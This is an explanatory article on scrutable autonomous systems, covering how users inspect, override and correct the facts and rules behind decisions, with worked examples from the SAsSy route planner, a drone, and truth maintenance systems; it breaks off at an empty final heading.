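# Scrutability of autonomous systems: how users inspect, override and correct what a system knows

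## What it means for a system to be scrutable

A computer system is scrutable when its users can inspect what led to a decision, tell the system that it is wrong, and change what it does. Suppose a driver asks her car's navigation system for a route home, and it directs her over a hill although the river road is shorter. The system still holds a flood report that the council issued for the river road two days ago. The driver lives by the river and saw this morning that the water had gone down. She can ignore the directions and take the river road, but tomorrow the system will direct her over the hill again, because ignoring the directions doesn't remove the flood report. If she could find and delete the report, tomorrow's route would follow the river.

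Navigation is a mild case, since the driver still steers. Tintarev, Kutlak and colleagues (2013), in *SAsSy*, use "autonomous system" to mean a machine or software that carries out tasks without constant human guidance. Their examples include unmanned vehicles, surgical robots and programs that gather information on the internet. They call existing systems opaque and argue that this limits their usefulness. Tintarev and Kutlak (2014), in *SAsSy*, a paper on a demonstrator from the same project, write that people struggle to find out why a system acted as it did, which alternatives it had, and why it rejected them. People who can't find this out may expect too much of the system or stop trusting it, which the paper says can lead to anything from inefficiency to danger.

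### Two traditions

The idea of scrutability entered computing through the study of user models. *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces* (Kay, 2001) describes a user model as the information that a program holds about a particular person and uses to adapt itself to her. The paper imagines an electronic newspaper called Mynews that picks stories for a reader named Jane. If Jane wonders why Mynews treats her as a fan of Flipper films, the program needs both the value it has stored for that interest and a record of how the value came about to answer her. Jane may have rated several films about animals highly, or ordered some from an online service that passes its data on. The record of where a stored fact came from, and when, is called its provenance.

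Kay's strongest reason for making systems scrutable is that users should be able to feel in control. She also cites the 1995 European directive on data protection, which required that people get the data about them in intelligible form, along with whatever was known about its source. *Mynews* is invented, but Kay's group also built real teaching software that works in a similar way. *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization*, a paper from the same university, describes a scrutable adaptive system as one that lets users "delve into" the way it has adapted to them.

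Definitions of scrutability differ on whether users must be able to change what a system holds about them. *Connectionist Recommendation in the Wild* (2018), a paper on course recommendations for students, reports that Kay's original definition asked only that learners could examine what a system held about them and, to a degree, how it had got there. Later authors also required that users could modify the model. Cheverst, Byun and colleagues (2005), in *Exploring Issues of User Model Transparency and Proactive Behaviour*, plot scrutability and control on separate axes. An experimental house in Colorado is low on both. It had more than 75 sensors and learning software that ran the lights, and its residents could neither examine its behaviour nor explicitly influence it.

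Research on explanation distinguishes scrutability from transparency. In *Explaining Recommendations*, a handbook chapter on software that suggests items such as films and books, Tintarev and Masthoff identify seven possible benefits of an explanation. Tintarev (2023), in an inaugural lecture, lists them as transparency, scrutability, trust, effectiveness, persuasiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Transparency means explaining how the system works, while scrutability means allowing users to tell the system that it is wrong. A shop that recommends a camping stove "because you bought a tent" is fairly transparent, but a customer who bought the tent as a present may have no way to tell the system so.

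Kay treats inspection as central to scrutability, while Tintarev and Masthoff class it as transparency and use scrutability to mean that users can tell the system it is wrong. A working definition has to cover both, and it also has to require that what users tell the system has an effect. A button that files a complaint lets users tell a system that it is wrong, but if nobody acts on the complaint, the system still leaves the river road out of the route.

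"Scrutability" has at least one competing meaning. *Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate explanations, uses it to mean whether an explanation corresponds exactly to the recommendation it accompanies. This check is useful to the people who design the model, but it doesn't give the user anything to change.

### Why explanation and correction need each other

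Suppose the navigation device displays "river road closed: flooding" but gives the driver no way to correct it. She knows which piece of information is out of date, but she can only disobey the device, on this trip and every later one. *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026), a paper on language models that stand in for interviewees, distinguishes in the same way between revealing the cause of an AI system's output and giving users a say in what follows. Tintarev and Kutlak add that even a user who understands the system must be able to cancel an action or suggest another one easily, and early enough for it to matter. Users must also be able to find the means of correction. In a small test of Kay's teaching software, one participant understood the explanation but could not work out how to change anything.

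If the driver has a full settings menu but no reason for the detour, she might guess that the device favours main roads and switch that preference off. The flood report would still keep the river road out of the route, and her other journeys would now run down farm tracks. Gianforme, Miranda and colleagues (2009) claim in *From Classic User Modeling to Scrutable User Modeling* that when users cannot scrutinise a system, their curiosity always corrupts the model. "Always" is probably too strong, but people who can't see a cause do tend to change things to find it.

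An explanation also helps the driver decide whether to correct anything. Without a stated reason, she cannot tell whether the device is relying on an outdated flood report or on a landslip from an hour ago that she hasn't heard about. An explanation lets her compare what she knows with what the device has stored, and sometimes she will find that she is the one who is mistaken.

### From input to action

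To find the right place for a correction, a user has to trace the decision from its inputs, such as a sensor reading, a number that somebody typed or a message from the council. The system stores some of these as facts, which are statements about particular things, such as "the river road is flooded". A rule lets the system infer one thing from others, and Tintarev and Kutlak give the example "if a road is flooded, it is closed". The facts and rules together make up the knowledge base. The system uses them to reach a derived conclusion, which nobody entered directly, in this case that the river road is closed. It then takes an action based on that conclusion, such as choosing a route over the hill.

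A person can intervene at several of these points. She can repair a sensor or weigh a load again, though a new reading does not erase a bad one already stored. She can retract a fact, which means withdrawing it without necessarily replacing it, or assert one, which means adding it. She can edit a rule. She can also refuse the action without changing anything in the system. Deleting only a derived conclusion is usually futile. If the driver deletes "the river road is closed" but leaves the flood report and the rule in place, the system will infer the closure again the next time it plans a route.

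Cheverst and colleagues built an office control system in which much of this sequence was open to the occupant. Sensors recorded temperature, humidity, noise, light, the state of the window and the fan, and the occupant's location. The software stored changes in a history, from which a learning algorithm derived IF-THEN rules for when the occupant wanted her fan on. One version of the algorithm gave each rule a confidence level. When the room grew warm enough to satisfy a rule, the system could ask whether to turn on the fan. The occupant could dismiss the suggestion. She could also look up the rule behind it and override the rule, so that the system would stop acting on it on later warm days too.

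### Overrides, edits and the faults they fit

A one-off override is a user's decision to act against the system's recommendation on one occasion. It leaves the system's knowledge unchanged. A persistent edit changes a stored fact, a rule or a parameter (a number that governs how the system computes its results), so it affects every later decision that depends on what the user changed. The office worker who dismisses a suggestion has made a one-off override. If she changes the rule, she has made a persistent edit, although Cheverst and colleagues use the word "over-ride" for that too.

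Tintarev and Kutlak's route planner lets users either override a route or edit the knowledge base. They argue for editing because users should not have to override the system every time if a similar task is likely to come up again. This argument holds only when something in the knowledge base is wrong. A driver who wants to take the coast road on a sunny Sunday doesn't dispute any stored fact, and if she deleted the motorway to get that route, it would be missing when she needed it on Monday. Overriding is also safer for someone in a hurry or in doubt, because a mistake would spoil only one trip instead of continuing to spoil trips until somebody noticed it.

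The remedy therefore depends on the fault.

| What is wrong | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The facts are right, but the user wants something else | The motorway is quicker; the driver prefers the coast | One-off override |
| A fact is outdated | The flood has gone down | Retract the fact |
| An input was never true | The device holds a height of 4 metres for a van that is 2 metres high | Retract the wrong value and assert the right one |
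| A fact is missing | A new bridge opened last week | Assert the fact |
| A rule is wrong | The device treats every snow-covered road as closed, even after the plough has been | Edit the rule |

An outdated fact and a wrong input can produce the same bad route, so a driver may not see at once which one caused it. The flood report was true on the day the council sent it, so the detour that day was correct. But if the van was never 4 metres high, every detour it made around a low bridge was a mistake, and someone may want to go back over those trips. (Logicians make a related distinction between updating beliefs when the world has changed and revising beliefs that were in error.) The outdated flood report only has to be removed for the planner to go back to treating the road as open. If the height is removed, the planner has nothing to compare with the bridge, so the driver has to supply the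 true figure, much as the driver in Tintarev and Kutlak's demonstration does with the weight of a delivery van.

Users can sometimes correct a rule by adding an exception instead of deleting it. Tintarev and Kutlak distinguish strict rules, which hold without exception, from defeasible ones, which usually hold. Their rule that snow-covered roads are usually closed is defeasible, so a user can add an exception for ploughed roads and the rule will still apply to the others. Deleting the rule would also fix the error about ploughed roads, but the system would then send drivers down roads still blocked by snow.

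In systems that learn from behaviour, the distinction between an override and an edit is less clear. The office system stored the occupant's use of the fan in the same history it learned its rules from, so an occupant who kept switching the fan off by hand was also giving the system evidence for a different rule, whether or not she meant to.

### Four questions to ask of any system

Systems described as scrutable can differ greatly in what users can see, what they can change, how widely a change takes effect, and who is allowed to make it.

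What users can see depends partly on how the system stores its knowledge. If it stores explicit rules, or separate entries such as a student's mastery of one skill, showing them is a policy decision that poses little technical difficulty, according to *Connectionist Recommendation in the Wild*. A neural network stores what it has learned in many numerical weights, and often no single entry corresponds to a belief about the user, so it is harder to identify what to show. Scrutability also depends on effort. *Scrutable AIED*, a handbook chapter on AI in education, ties it to the work a learner must do to understand the parts of a system she cares about, so a log that takes an engineer an afternoon to decipher does very little for her. The chapter proposes benchmark questions, at least some of which a learner should be able to answer.

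A system can offer users many controls that affect only its output. *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* describes controls that let people reject a generated suggestion, revise it or accept only part of it. These controls give users real power over a suggestion, but they may not change whatever produced it, so the next suggestion may have the same fault.

How far a change reaches depends partly on its scope, the range of later situations to which the system applies it. When the driver deletes the flood report, the deletion might hold for this trip, for all her trips, or for every driver whose device draws on the same data. Reach also depends on propagation, which means updating the conclusions that were derived from whatever has changed. If the device has already computed an arrival time and a fuel stop for the hill route, it has to update these along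 with the route. Otherwise, it will direct the driver along the river but remind her to refuel at the top of the hill.

There is no general answer to who may make a change, but Gianforme and colleagues consider the question for user models. They want users to be able to check and correct what a system has stored about them, because the system may have drawn its inferences from somebody else's behaviour. A friend may have borrowed the account, or a helper may have dictated a string of complicated commands that give a false picture of the user's own habits. They concede that users may also lie, for instance to appear as experts, or alter the model out of curiosity, but they do not think this is sufficient reason to deny users control. Their conclusion is easiest to accept when a model describes the person editing it, since most of the harm from a bad edit then falls on that person. A flood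 report concerns other people, and if the driver is wrong about the river and her deletion reaches every car in the county, strangers may drive into the water. It seems reasonable to confine her change to her own device until somebody else has confirmed it.

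## A delivery van and a drone: questioning a plan and changing the facts behind it

Tintarev and Kutlak built their route planner within Scrutable Autonomous Systems (SAsSy), a Scottish research project that ran from September 2012 to January 2016. The University of Aberdeen, which hosted the project, described a broader aim than planning one van's route. Several robots or programs would agree on a joint plan by exchanging arguments, and the software would record who had argued for what, so that a person could later find out why they had chosen that plan. In the university's example, one agent proposes a cheap action, another objects that it doesn't resolve safety concerns, and they settle on a safer one. The van was a simplified scenario for showing the method.

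People who work with a planner often know something that it has not stored, but they usually can't tell what is missing, and a real knowledge base is too large to read through. In *Scrutable Plan Enactment via Argumentation and Natural Language Generation*, Caminada, Kutlak and colleagues therefore let the user start from the plan. She asks why the system chose an action, then asks about the reason it gives, and can continue down to single stored facts. If she finds a gap, she fills it, and the system plans again.

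### From rules to arguments

Everything in SAsSy's knowledge base is a rule, either strict or defeasible (open to exceptions). A fact, such as "There is an accident on the bridge", is a rule without conditions. The program handles facts like any other rule, and a user can add or remove both facts and rules with conditions.

The program builds an argument by chaining rules, so that the conclusion of one satisfies the condition of the next. For the van, the stored record of an accident satisfies the condition of a rule that accidents slow the traffic. Slow traffic then satisfies the condition of a second rule, whose conclusion is that the road through Stirling is faster. Together these rules form an argument for Stirling. The part that ends with slow traffic is also an argument, which logicians call a sub-argument.

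One argument can rebut another by contradicting its final conclusion or the conclusion of a sub-argument. Someone could rebut the final conclusion of the argument for Stirling by arguing for the direct road, or rebut a sub-argument by arguing that the traffic is moving. An argument can also undercut another by showing that one of its rules doesn't apply, as when a plough has cleared a road that snow would usually close. Caminada and Kutlak's team let users rebut any claim that relies on a defeasible rule at any step, even if the last step was strict. A widely used alternative requires the objector to find the defeasible step and attack it there, which the team thought was less natural for people.

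Attacks between arguments are often mutual because their conclusions contradict each other, so the designers rank the rules by preference. When two arguments attack each other, only the attack from the argument with the more preferred rule succeeds. A successful attack is called a defeat. Strict rules outrank all defeasible ones.

### Working out which arguments stand

To decide what to accept, the program in effect gives every argument one of three labels:

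- An argument is IN if every argument that defeats it is OUT. An argument that nothing defeats is therefore IN.
- It is OUT if at least one argument that defeats it is IN.
- Otherwise it is UNDEC, for undecided.

The system acts on the conclusions of the arguments that are IN. Some sets of arguments allow several consistent labellings, and SAsSy mainly used the most cautious one, which leaves as many arguments as possible undecided. The arguments that are IN under this labelling form what logicians call the grounded extension. Since the van can take only one road, the team was more interested in explaining what the system had to accept than all the combinations it might have accepted.

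A simplified version of the van's choice has two arguments. The Direct argument is that the van should drive straight to Perth by default. The Stirling argument is that the accident causes slow traffic, so the van should take the detour. If the two rank equally, each defeats the other, and three labellings satisfy the definitions: Direct IN and Stirling OUT, Direct OUT and Stirling IN, or both UNDEC. The cautious labelling marks both UNDEC, which leaves the system without a route. Tintarev and Kutlak included the preference ordering to reduce such deadlocks.

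Now suppose the designers rank the default rule below all others. Direct no longer defeats Stirling, and nothing else does, so Stirling is IN. Stirling defeats Direct, so Direct is OUT and the van takes the detour.

Next, we can add a traffic camera, which isn't in the demonstration, that shows cars moving freely, and rank its report above the rules that make up the Stirling argument. The Camera argument attacks Stirling's intermediate claim that traffic is slow. Nothing defeats Camera, so it is IN. Camera defeats Stirling, so Stirling is OUT. Stirling was Direct's only defeater, so Direct is IN again.

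| Situation | Direct | Stirling | Camera | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct and Stirling rank equally | UNDEC | UNDEC | absent | none |
| The default ranks lowest | OUT | IN | absent | through Stirling |
| The camera contradicts the slow traffic | IN | OUT | IN | straight to Perth |
| The driver retracts the accident instead | IN | cannot be built | absent | straight to Perth |

The last two rows give the same route but leave different facts in the knowledge base. Adding the camera's report leaves the accident in place, so if someone later withdraws the report, the argument for Stirling holds again. Retracting the accident removes the premise of that argument, and someone would have to enter the accident again to restore it.

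A column of labels is of little use to a driver, so the project presents the reasoning as a discussion between a proponent, who defends one argument, and an opponent. In one version, the Grounded Discussion Game, the proponent opens by claiming that Direct has to be accepted. The opponent replies that Stirling could be accepted. The proponent answers with Camera, which the opponent can't attack and has to concede. The opponent then has to withdraw Stirling and concede Direct, so the proponent wins. Without the camera, the proponent has no answer to Stirling and loses. The proponent has a winning strategy exactly when the argument is in the grounded extension, so playing the game explains the argument's label.

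The demonstrator takes the proponent's side when a user asks why something holds and the opponent's side when she asks why it doesn't. It brings up only the arguments she questions, which keeps the explanation short. However, it uses a different game, the grounded persuasion game, which is not sound, meaning that a win does not guarantee that the argument is acceptable. A user could therefore in principle lose a discussion even though the labelling supports her position.

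### The driver asks why

*Demo* (Tintarev and Kutlak, 2014) describes a driver who takes a package from Edinburgh to Inverness and then drives back. Her screen shows the plan as a graph at the top, with the current and next steps and a box for typing questions and commands below it. From Edinburgh she can go to Stirling, Kincardine or Perth, and the system proposes Stirling.

She types "why out Perth1", where the 1 marks the outbound journey. The system replies that Stirling is faster because the traffic is very slow. If that doesn't satisfy her, she can type "why traffic_very_slow" and learn that there is an accident on the bridge. In two questions, she can trace a proposed action to a stored fact, which she can compare with what she sees through the windscreen.

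If she sees that the road is clear, she can get to Perth in two ways. She can type "next Perth1", an override that sends the van to Perth but leaves the accident in the knowledge base. Or she can type "retract accident on bridge". The system then deletes the fact, which was its reason for preferring Stirling, and recommends the direct road again. The choice could matter on the same trip, because the graph contains a second set of places for the drive home and the override names only the outbound Perth. If the stored accident also counts against the bridge in the other direction, the system would again advise her against crossing it on the way back if she had only used the override.

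Both remedies require her to know the system's vocabulary. The demonstrator accepted only fixed symbols such as "Perth1", and Tintarev and Kutlak planned to show users which ones were available. They also left a defeasible rule's exceptions out of the English text, since such a rule holds only usually. This shortens the sentences but hides part of what a user might want to correct. A driver who reads that snow-covered roads are usually closed can't tell whether the rule already has an exception for ploughed roads. She might add an exception that is already there, or never discover that someone has entered a bad one.

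### A van with no weight

The driver also asks why she can't go through Kincardine. The system answers that the bridge there carries at most 10 tons and that her van weighs 15. The van has never weighed 15 tons, so this is a wrong input rather than an outdated fact like the accident. In Tintarev and Kutlak's longer dialogue, the driver types "retract vehicle weight 15", the system confirms the deletion, and she then types "assert vehicle weight 5".

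Between those two commands, the system has no recorded weight for the van. Neither paper describes what it would conclude at that moment, but the design suggests that it would treat the Kincardine bridge as open, provided nothing else counted against it. The argument against Kincardine needs both the limit and the weight, so the program can't build it without the weight, just as it couldn't build the argument for Stirling once the accident had gone. This does no harm for a 5-ton van. But if the driver of a 15-ton lorry deleted its weight and was interrupted before entering a new one, or deleted a correct figure by mistake, the system could route her over a bridge with a 10-ton limit.

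This is an inference, and it depends on how the designers wrote the rule. They could have required a known weight below the limit before allowing the crossing, in which case deleting the weight would keep the bridge closed. The two versions differ only when the system has no weight recorded for the van, so a designer who tests the rule with ordinary vans would not notice the difference.

The order of the commands also matters. If the driver asserts 5 before she retracts 15, the system briefly holds two weights. Argumentation can handle contradictory facts, but unless another rule favours the new figure, the argument from 15 tons still blocks the bridge until she retracts it. A single "replace" command would avoid this overlap, but it wouldn't establish that 5 is correct. Nothing in the dialogue suggests that the system checks the new weight against the type of vehicle or requests its source.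 Aircraft crews have encountered the more dangerous version of this fault, in which the recorded weight is lower than the real load.

### When a lasting change pays

Tintarev and Kutlak recommend an edit when a situation is likely to recur. How often it has to recur to justify the edit depends on how much work the edit takes and what happens if the edit is wrong.

Suppose, for illustration, that an override takes the driver 1 minute each time. An edit takes 5 minutes once, because the driver has to find the fact and make sure that it is false. There is also a 2% chance that the edit is mistaken and loses 300 minutes, perhaps because the van has to turn back and wait. The expected loss is 0.02 × 300 = 6 minutes, so the edit takes 5 + 6 = 11 minutes on average. Overrides take the same total time after 11 recurrences, and from the twelfth on the edit saves time on average. If the chance of a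 mistake were 5%, the break-even point would rise to 20 recurrences. If the chance stayed at 2% but the edit itself took no time, the break-even point would be 6 recurrences.

With these numbers, the van's weight is well worth correcting, because it comes up every time the system considers a bridge with a weight limit. For a single driver, the accident probably isn't worth correcting, because somebody will clear the bridge in a few hours and she won't cross it twelve times before then. That goes against Tintarev and Kutlak, who use the accident to illustrate when an edit makes sense. Their case is stronger if many drivers share the same facts, because the accident could then come up dozens of times in an afternoon.

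### Who may change what other drivers inherit

Sharing also increases the total time a mistake can waste. Suppose 20 drivers use one knowledge base, and a wrong edit makes each of them lose 300 minutes. The edit still takes one person 5 minutes, but the expected loss grows to 20 × 6 = 120 minutes, for a total of 125. Each driver would have to meet the problem more than six times before overriding took longer than editing. Sharing spreads the effort of the edit over 20 people but does not change the risk to each person. If somebody notices the error after it has affected only one driver, the expected total is just 11 minutes, and the edit saves time the first time all 20 reach the bridge. The case for letting a driver edit shared facts therefore depends heavily on how quickly others can discover a wrong edit.

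The demonstrator offers little help with that, since neither the papers on the van nor the paper by Caminada and colleagues describes a check on who is typing, approval by a second person or a log of edits. This is unsurprising in a demonstration with one imaginary driver. Tintarev and Kutlak planned experiments on adapting the system to people's responsibilities, so that someone in charge of all deliveries at an airport would get different information from someone following one package. They don't extend this plan to what each person may change.

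Parts of the wider project could have supplied what is missing. The University of Aberdeen planned to record which agent argued for what in joint decisions, and that record could also have held the names of people who edited facts. The university's *Scrutable Autonomous Systems (SAsSy)* also describes people who suggest alternatives to a plan and justify them. The van's driver, however, can remove the accident from the system's facts by typing a command, without justifying the change.

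A shared system could instead store her correction as a counterargument, like the camera in the worked example. The accident report would stay on file next to her statement that the bridge is clear, and a ranking of sources would decide which one prevails. A dispatcher could see both and restore the old conclusion by withdrawing the driver's statement. That would be slower than deletion, and someone would have to decide whether a driver at the bridge outranks a traffic service. But the choice needn't be the same for every fact. It makes sense to give a driver at the bridge considerable authority on whether traffic is moving, and much less on how much weight the bridge can carry.

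### A drone diverted to another airfield

Caminada and colleagues applied the same software to a drone whose mission is to photograph an area and then land, normally at its base. A human operator either confirms each action or steps in only when she disagrees. After the photographs, the system announces that the drone will fly to airfield B.

The operator asks why the system rejected the base and learns that a malfunction requires an immediate landing. When she asks about airfield A, it answers that visibility there is too low for a visual landing. Finally, she asks about an automated landing at A, and the system answers that it has detected no instrument landing system there.

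Caminada and colleagues want operators to be able to update obsolete information, and several facts in this example could need updating. If the fog at A has lifted, the operator can retract the low visibility, which removes the objection to a visual landing. For landing equipment, "none detected" may mean that airfield A has none or only that the drone failed to pick up its signal, and an operator who knows the airfield could assert that the equipment is there. Either correction might bring A back into consideration, since the drone needs only one way of landing. Neither would make returning to base an option, because the objection to the base is the malfunction.

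The drone operator has much less time to question a plan or change the facts behind it than a van driver parked in Edinburgh. Tintarev and Kutlak say explanations should be short because the operator of an unmanned vehicle may have only moments to understand the reasoning and change course.

### Preferences and time

SAsSy's explanations don't cover the reasons for its preferences. In another of the project's examples, a drone has to choose between two runways. The nearer one is short, and landing there with heavy surveillance equipment is dangerous. To reach the farther one, the drone has to use its reserve fuel. It chooses the farther one because the designers ranked using the reserve above landing on the short runway. An operator can ask about the fuel, the weight and the runways, but the discussion game only covers arguments, and the ranking isn't one. If she thinks the designers got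 their priorities wrong, she has no argument to attack, even though the ranking may be what needs correcting. One proposed remedy is to turn preferences into arguments that users can question like the rest.

The system also doesn't account for time, so its facts don't expire. An accident correctly reported on Monday morning counts just as strongly against the bridge on Thursday, unless someone retracts it. If accident reports expired after three hours, the driver wouldn't need to edit anything. A van's weight shouldn't expire that way, so the designers would have to set different lifetimes for different facts. Researchers have proposed forms of argumentation that include time, but in 2020 these were still only abstract, and SAsSy's team would have had to develop a version that works with actual rules.

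Later work gives users a more structured way to ask questions. *Argument Schemes and Dialogue for Explainable Planning* (Mahesar and Parsons, 2021) defines a standard form of argument for each part of a plan. The argument for an action, for instance, rests on the premise that the action's preconditions hold in the current state. Each form comes with critical questions that a user can ask about its premises. An explanation is acceptable only if the planning model supports none of the objections to it. This works well for a user who wants to know whether a plan follows from the model. It helps the driver with the misrecorded van less, because she objects that the model itself is wrong, and a model that records the figure as 15 tons won't support her objection.

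### Do people reason the way the system does?

SAsSy's designers hoped that formal argumentation would resemble human reasoning closely enough for people to follow it. Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren tested this online in *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*. Of the 366 people who began, 199 failed a short English test and 6 didn't finish, which left 161. Each read one of eight short texts about a weather forecast, a political debate, a used car or a romance.

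In the four basic texts, two characters, AAA and BBB, contradict each other, and there is a reason to prefer BBB's view, which the formal theory accepts. The four extended texts add a point that revives AAA's argument, and the theory then leaves the question open. In the debate, for example, a financial expert counters a politician with a document, and in the extended version the moderator mentions newer research that disputes it. Participants chose AAA's position, BBB's position or "cannot determine".

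| Subject | Chose BBB after the basic text | Chose "cannot determine" after the extended text |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | 50.0% | 63.2% |
| Politics | 63.2% | 68.4% |
| Used car | 68.2% | 52.4% |
| Romance | 68.8% | 16.0% |

People mostly agreed with the theory, but the exceptions are more useful for designing a scrutable system. In the extended romance, 48% sided with AAA and only 16% gave the theory's answer. The weather and used-car texts have the same logical form, yet 45% of those who read the basic weather text couldn't decide, against about 32% for the car. One of them explained that weather forecasts are "notoriously inaccurate", which the text hadn't mentioned. Each percentage is rough, with only about 20 readers per text, but Cerutti and colleagues plausibly suggest that people bring in knowledge of the subject that the formal version lacks. When a driver rejects a conclusion that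 follows from the stored facts, she may be relying on a fact that nobody has stored, and telling the system that fact would help her more than another explanation.

The logic in this experiment treated preferences as arguments, which the van demonstrator did not, and the researchers wrote the texts by hand to make them fluent. The results therefore don't show that people would follow the demonstrator's own output. *On Natural Language Generation of Formal Argumentation* (2017) calls the results of early studies on human and formal argument inconclusive and adds that people often need considerable training to use diagrams of arguments. Cramer and Guillaume (2018) later tested which of several formal ways of accepting arguments best predicts human judgement, and added a stage in which participants deliberated in groups.

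Users can follow the reasons for a plan only if they can read the plan. *Effects of Individual Differences in Working Memory on Plan Presentational Choices* (Tintarev and Masthoff, 2016) reports four experiments on how to display plans. In a laboratory study, 37 psychology students looked at small plans and judged whether statements about them were true, such as whether someone gives grapes to Mary. Highlighting the relevant steps cut the typical response time from about 3.0 to 2.6 seconds (converted back from the logarithms in the paper). Error rates were 5% with helpful highlighting, 5% with no highlighting and 8% when the highlighting marked the wrong steps, so the evidence that helpful highlighting reduces errors compared with a plain plan is weaker than the evidence that it speeds up responses.

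Participants made the most mistakes when a statement was true but the highlighting pointed elsewhere. Tintarev and Masthoff suggest that participants had learned to rely on the highlighting. A planner that highlights what it selects as relevant could likewise draw a user's attention away from the step that depends on a false fact.

With larger plans the benefit mostly disappeared. In an online experiment, 67 people answered ten questions about a delivery plan with trucks and an aircraft while trying to remember a list of words. People with the plain plan averaged 5.73 correct answers, those whose display hid irrelevant steps averaged 5.81, and those with highlighting averaged 6.42, but these differences were not statistically significant. After the researchers adjusted for digit span (how many digits each person could hold in memory), highlighting showed a reliable advantage over the plain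 plan, but hiding steps did not. They conclude that highlighting helped people with poor memories less, but their fitted figures show the largest gains for people with short digit spans. A laboratory experiment with another 67 people and a simpler notation also found no significant difference between the displays.

Another experiment is relevant to SAsSy's practice of giving information only on request. Sixty-six people worked with written plans that were either shown in full or collapsed so that they had to open the parts they wanted. Those with the full text answered about 5.2 of 6 questions correctly and the others about 4.6, but this difference was again not reliable. None of the four experiments required anyone to find and correct a false fact. By 2020 the team had still not fully evaluated its explanation tool with users.

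### Shorter answers, and what they leave out

When the driver asks "why out Perth1", she wants to know why the system prefers Stirling to Perth. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studies explanations that answer this sort of question. A BDI (belief, desire and intention) agent is a program that chooses actions according to its stored beliefs, its goals and a set of plans. A full explanation lists everything that led to an action, while a contrastive one lists only what made the agent choose it over a particular alternative.

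In one example, an agent uses its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including the beliefs that the agent has a card and that Ann, who keeps a coffee machine in her office, is out. When asked the contrastive question of why it took its own card and not a colleague's, the agent gives two reasons, that it has a card and that it prefers its own. Unlike SAsSy, it can state a preference as a reason. Winikoff generated 1,000 random sets of goals and plans to measure how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones. Once full explanations had more than about ten parts, the typical contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length as the full ones grew.

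He then collected 161 responses online and analysed 104, dropping those from people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. Participants read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone, and received full explanations, contrastive ones or none. On a five-point scale, median trust in the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. Both differences were significant. When participants compared the two kinds directly, they preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the rest.

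The group without explanations did not differ significantly in trust from either of the other groups. In two scenarios, its members were more confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had read a full explanation. Winikoff suspects that explanations reduce confidence when they are too long or complicated. Lower confidence was a bad result here because the systems were trustworthy, but it isn't necessarily bad for someone who has to catch errors. The study didn't measure whether either kind of explanation helps people notice when a system is working from a false belief.

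The coffee example gives some reason for doubt. Suppose Ann came back ten minutes ago. The full explanation includes the outdated belief that she is out, and a user who has just passed her in the corridor could correct it. The contrastive answer about the two cards omits Ann because her absence has nothing to do with whose card the agent used. Something similar may have happened in one of the pancake scenarios, where participants preferred the full explanation. The contrastive one compared two ways of flipping the pancake, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff advises letting users name the alternative they have in mind. The van's driver can do that by typing "Perth1", but a user who doesn't yet suspect which fact is wrong may have to ask about several alternatives before finding it.

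## Truth maintenance: what follows when a fact is withdrawn

When the van's driver retracted the report of the accident, the planner dropped the detour because it could no longer build the argument for taking it. Many programs instead infer a conclusion once, store it with the facts, and from then on treat it as though someone had entered it. If a user deletes the original fact, the conclusion remains, with nothing left to support it.

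A warehouse robot has to move a crate to the upper floor. It has stored that the crate weighs 80 kg and that the lift's limit is 50 kg. From these facts it infers that the crate is too heavy for the lift and that it should use the ramp. Technicians are also servicing the lift this week, which is a second reason to use the ramp. A worker then notices that 80 kg is the weight of a different crate and deletes it. The robot should now drop "too heavy for the lift" but keep "use the ramp", because the lift is still being serviced. To get both right, it needs a record of the reasons for each conclusion.

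### Recording the reasons

In *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance*, Doyle (1978) described a program that keeps such a record. He published a fuller account in 1979. His truth maintenance system works alongside a problem solver, the part of the software that draws inferences. The problem solver passes each inference to the truth maintenance system, which works out which statements currently have support.

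The system stores each statement as a node and each reason for a statement as a justification. The usual kind of justification has an in-list and an out-list. It is valid when every node on its in-list is "in" (the system currently accepts it) and every node on its out-list is "out" (the system doesn't). A node is in if at least one of its justifications is valid. SAsSy labels arguments in a similar way, but Doyle labels single statements and has no "undecided" label.

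A fact that someone enters directly has a justification with two empty lists, so the justification is always valid. An ordinary inference has only an in-list. The out-list is for assumptions, which the system makes because it has no reason against them. For example, the robot might have a rule that if the crate has to go upstairs, it takes the lift unless there is a reason to use the ramp.

| Statement | Justification | After the worker deletes the weight | After the servicing ends too |
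|---|---|---|---|
| The crate weighs 80 kg | entered | out | out |
| The lift's limit is 50 kg | entered | in | in |
| Technicians are servicing the lift | entered | in | out |
| The crate has to go upstairs | entered | in | in |
| The crate is too heavy for the lift | in-list: weight, limit | out | out |
| Store the crate on the bottom shelf | in-list: weight | out | out |
| Use the ramp | in-list: too heavy; or in-list: servicing | in | out |
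| Allow four minutes for the trip | in-list: use the ramp | in | out |
| Use the lift | in-list: has to go upstairs; out-list: use the ramp | out | in |

When the worker deletes the weight, the system follows the recorded links forward to every conclusion that rested on it. "Too heavy" and "bottom shelf" had no other justification, so they go out. "Use the ramp" loses one justification but keeps the other, so it stays in, and so does the four-minute allowance. On Friday the technicians finish and someone deletes the servicing entry. "Use the ramp" and the four-minute allowance go out, and the lift comes in.

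The robot is now ready to take a crate of unknown weight up in the lift. The same gap appeared with the van that had no weight. Doyle insists on distinguishing a statement that is out, meaning it lacks a reason, from one that is false, meaning the system accepts its negation. Here "too heavy" is out, but nobody has established that the crate is light enough. Doyle found that programmers who confused the two sometimes wrote justifications that no labelling could satisfy.

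Nodes that go out remain in the database. If the worker discovers that 80 kg was correct after all and enters it again, the system restores its conclusion about the bottom shelf without new inference, because it still has the justification that links that conclusion to the weight.

### Figures that refuse to go

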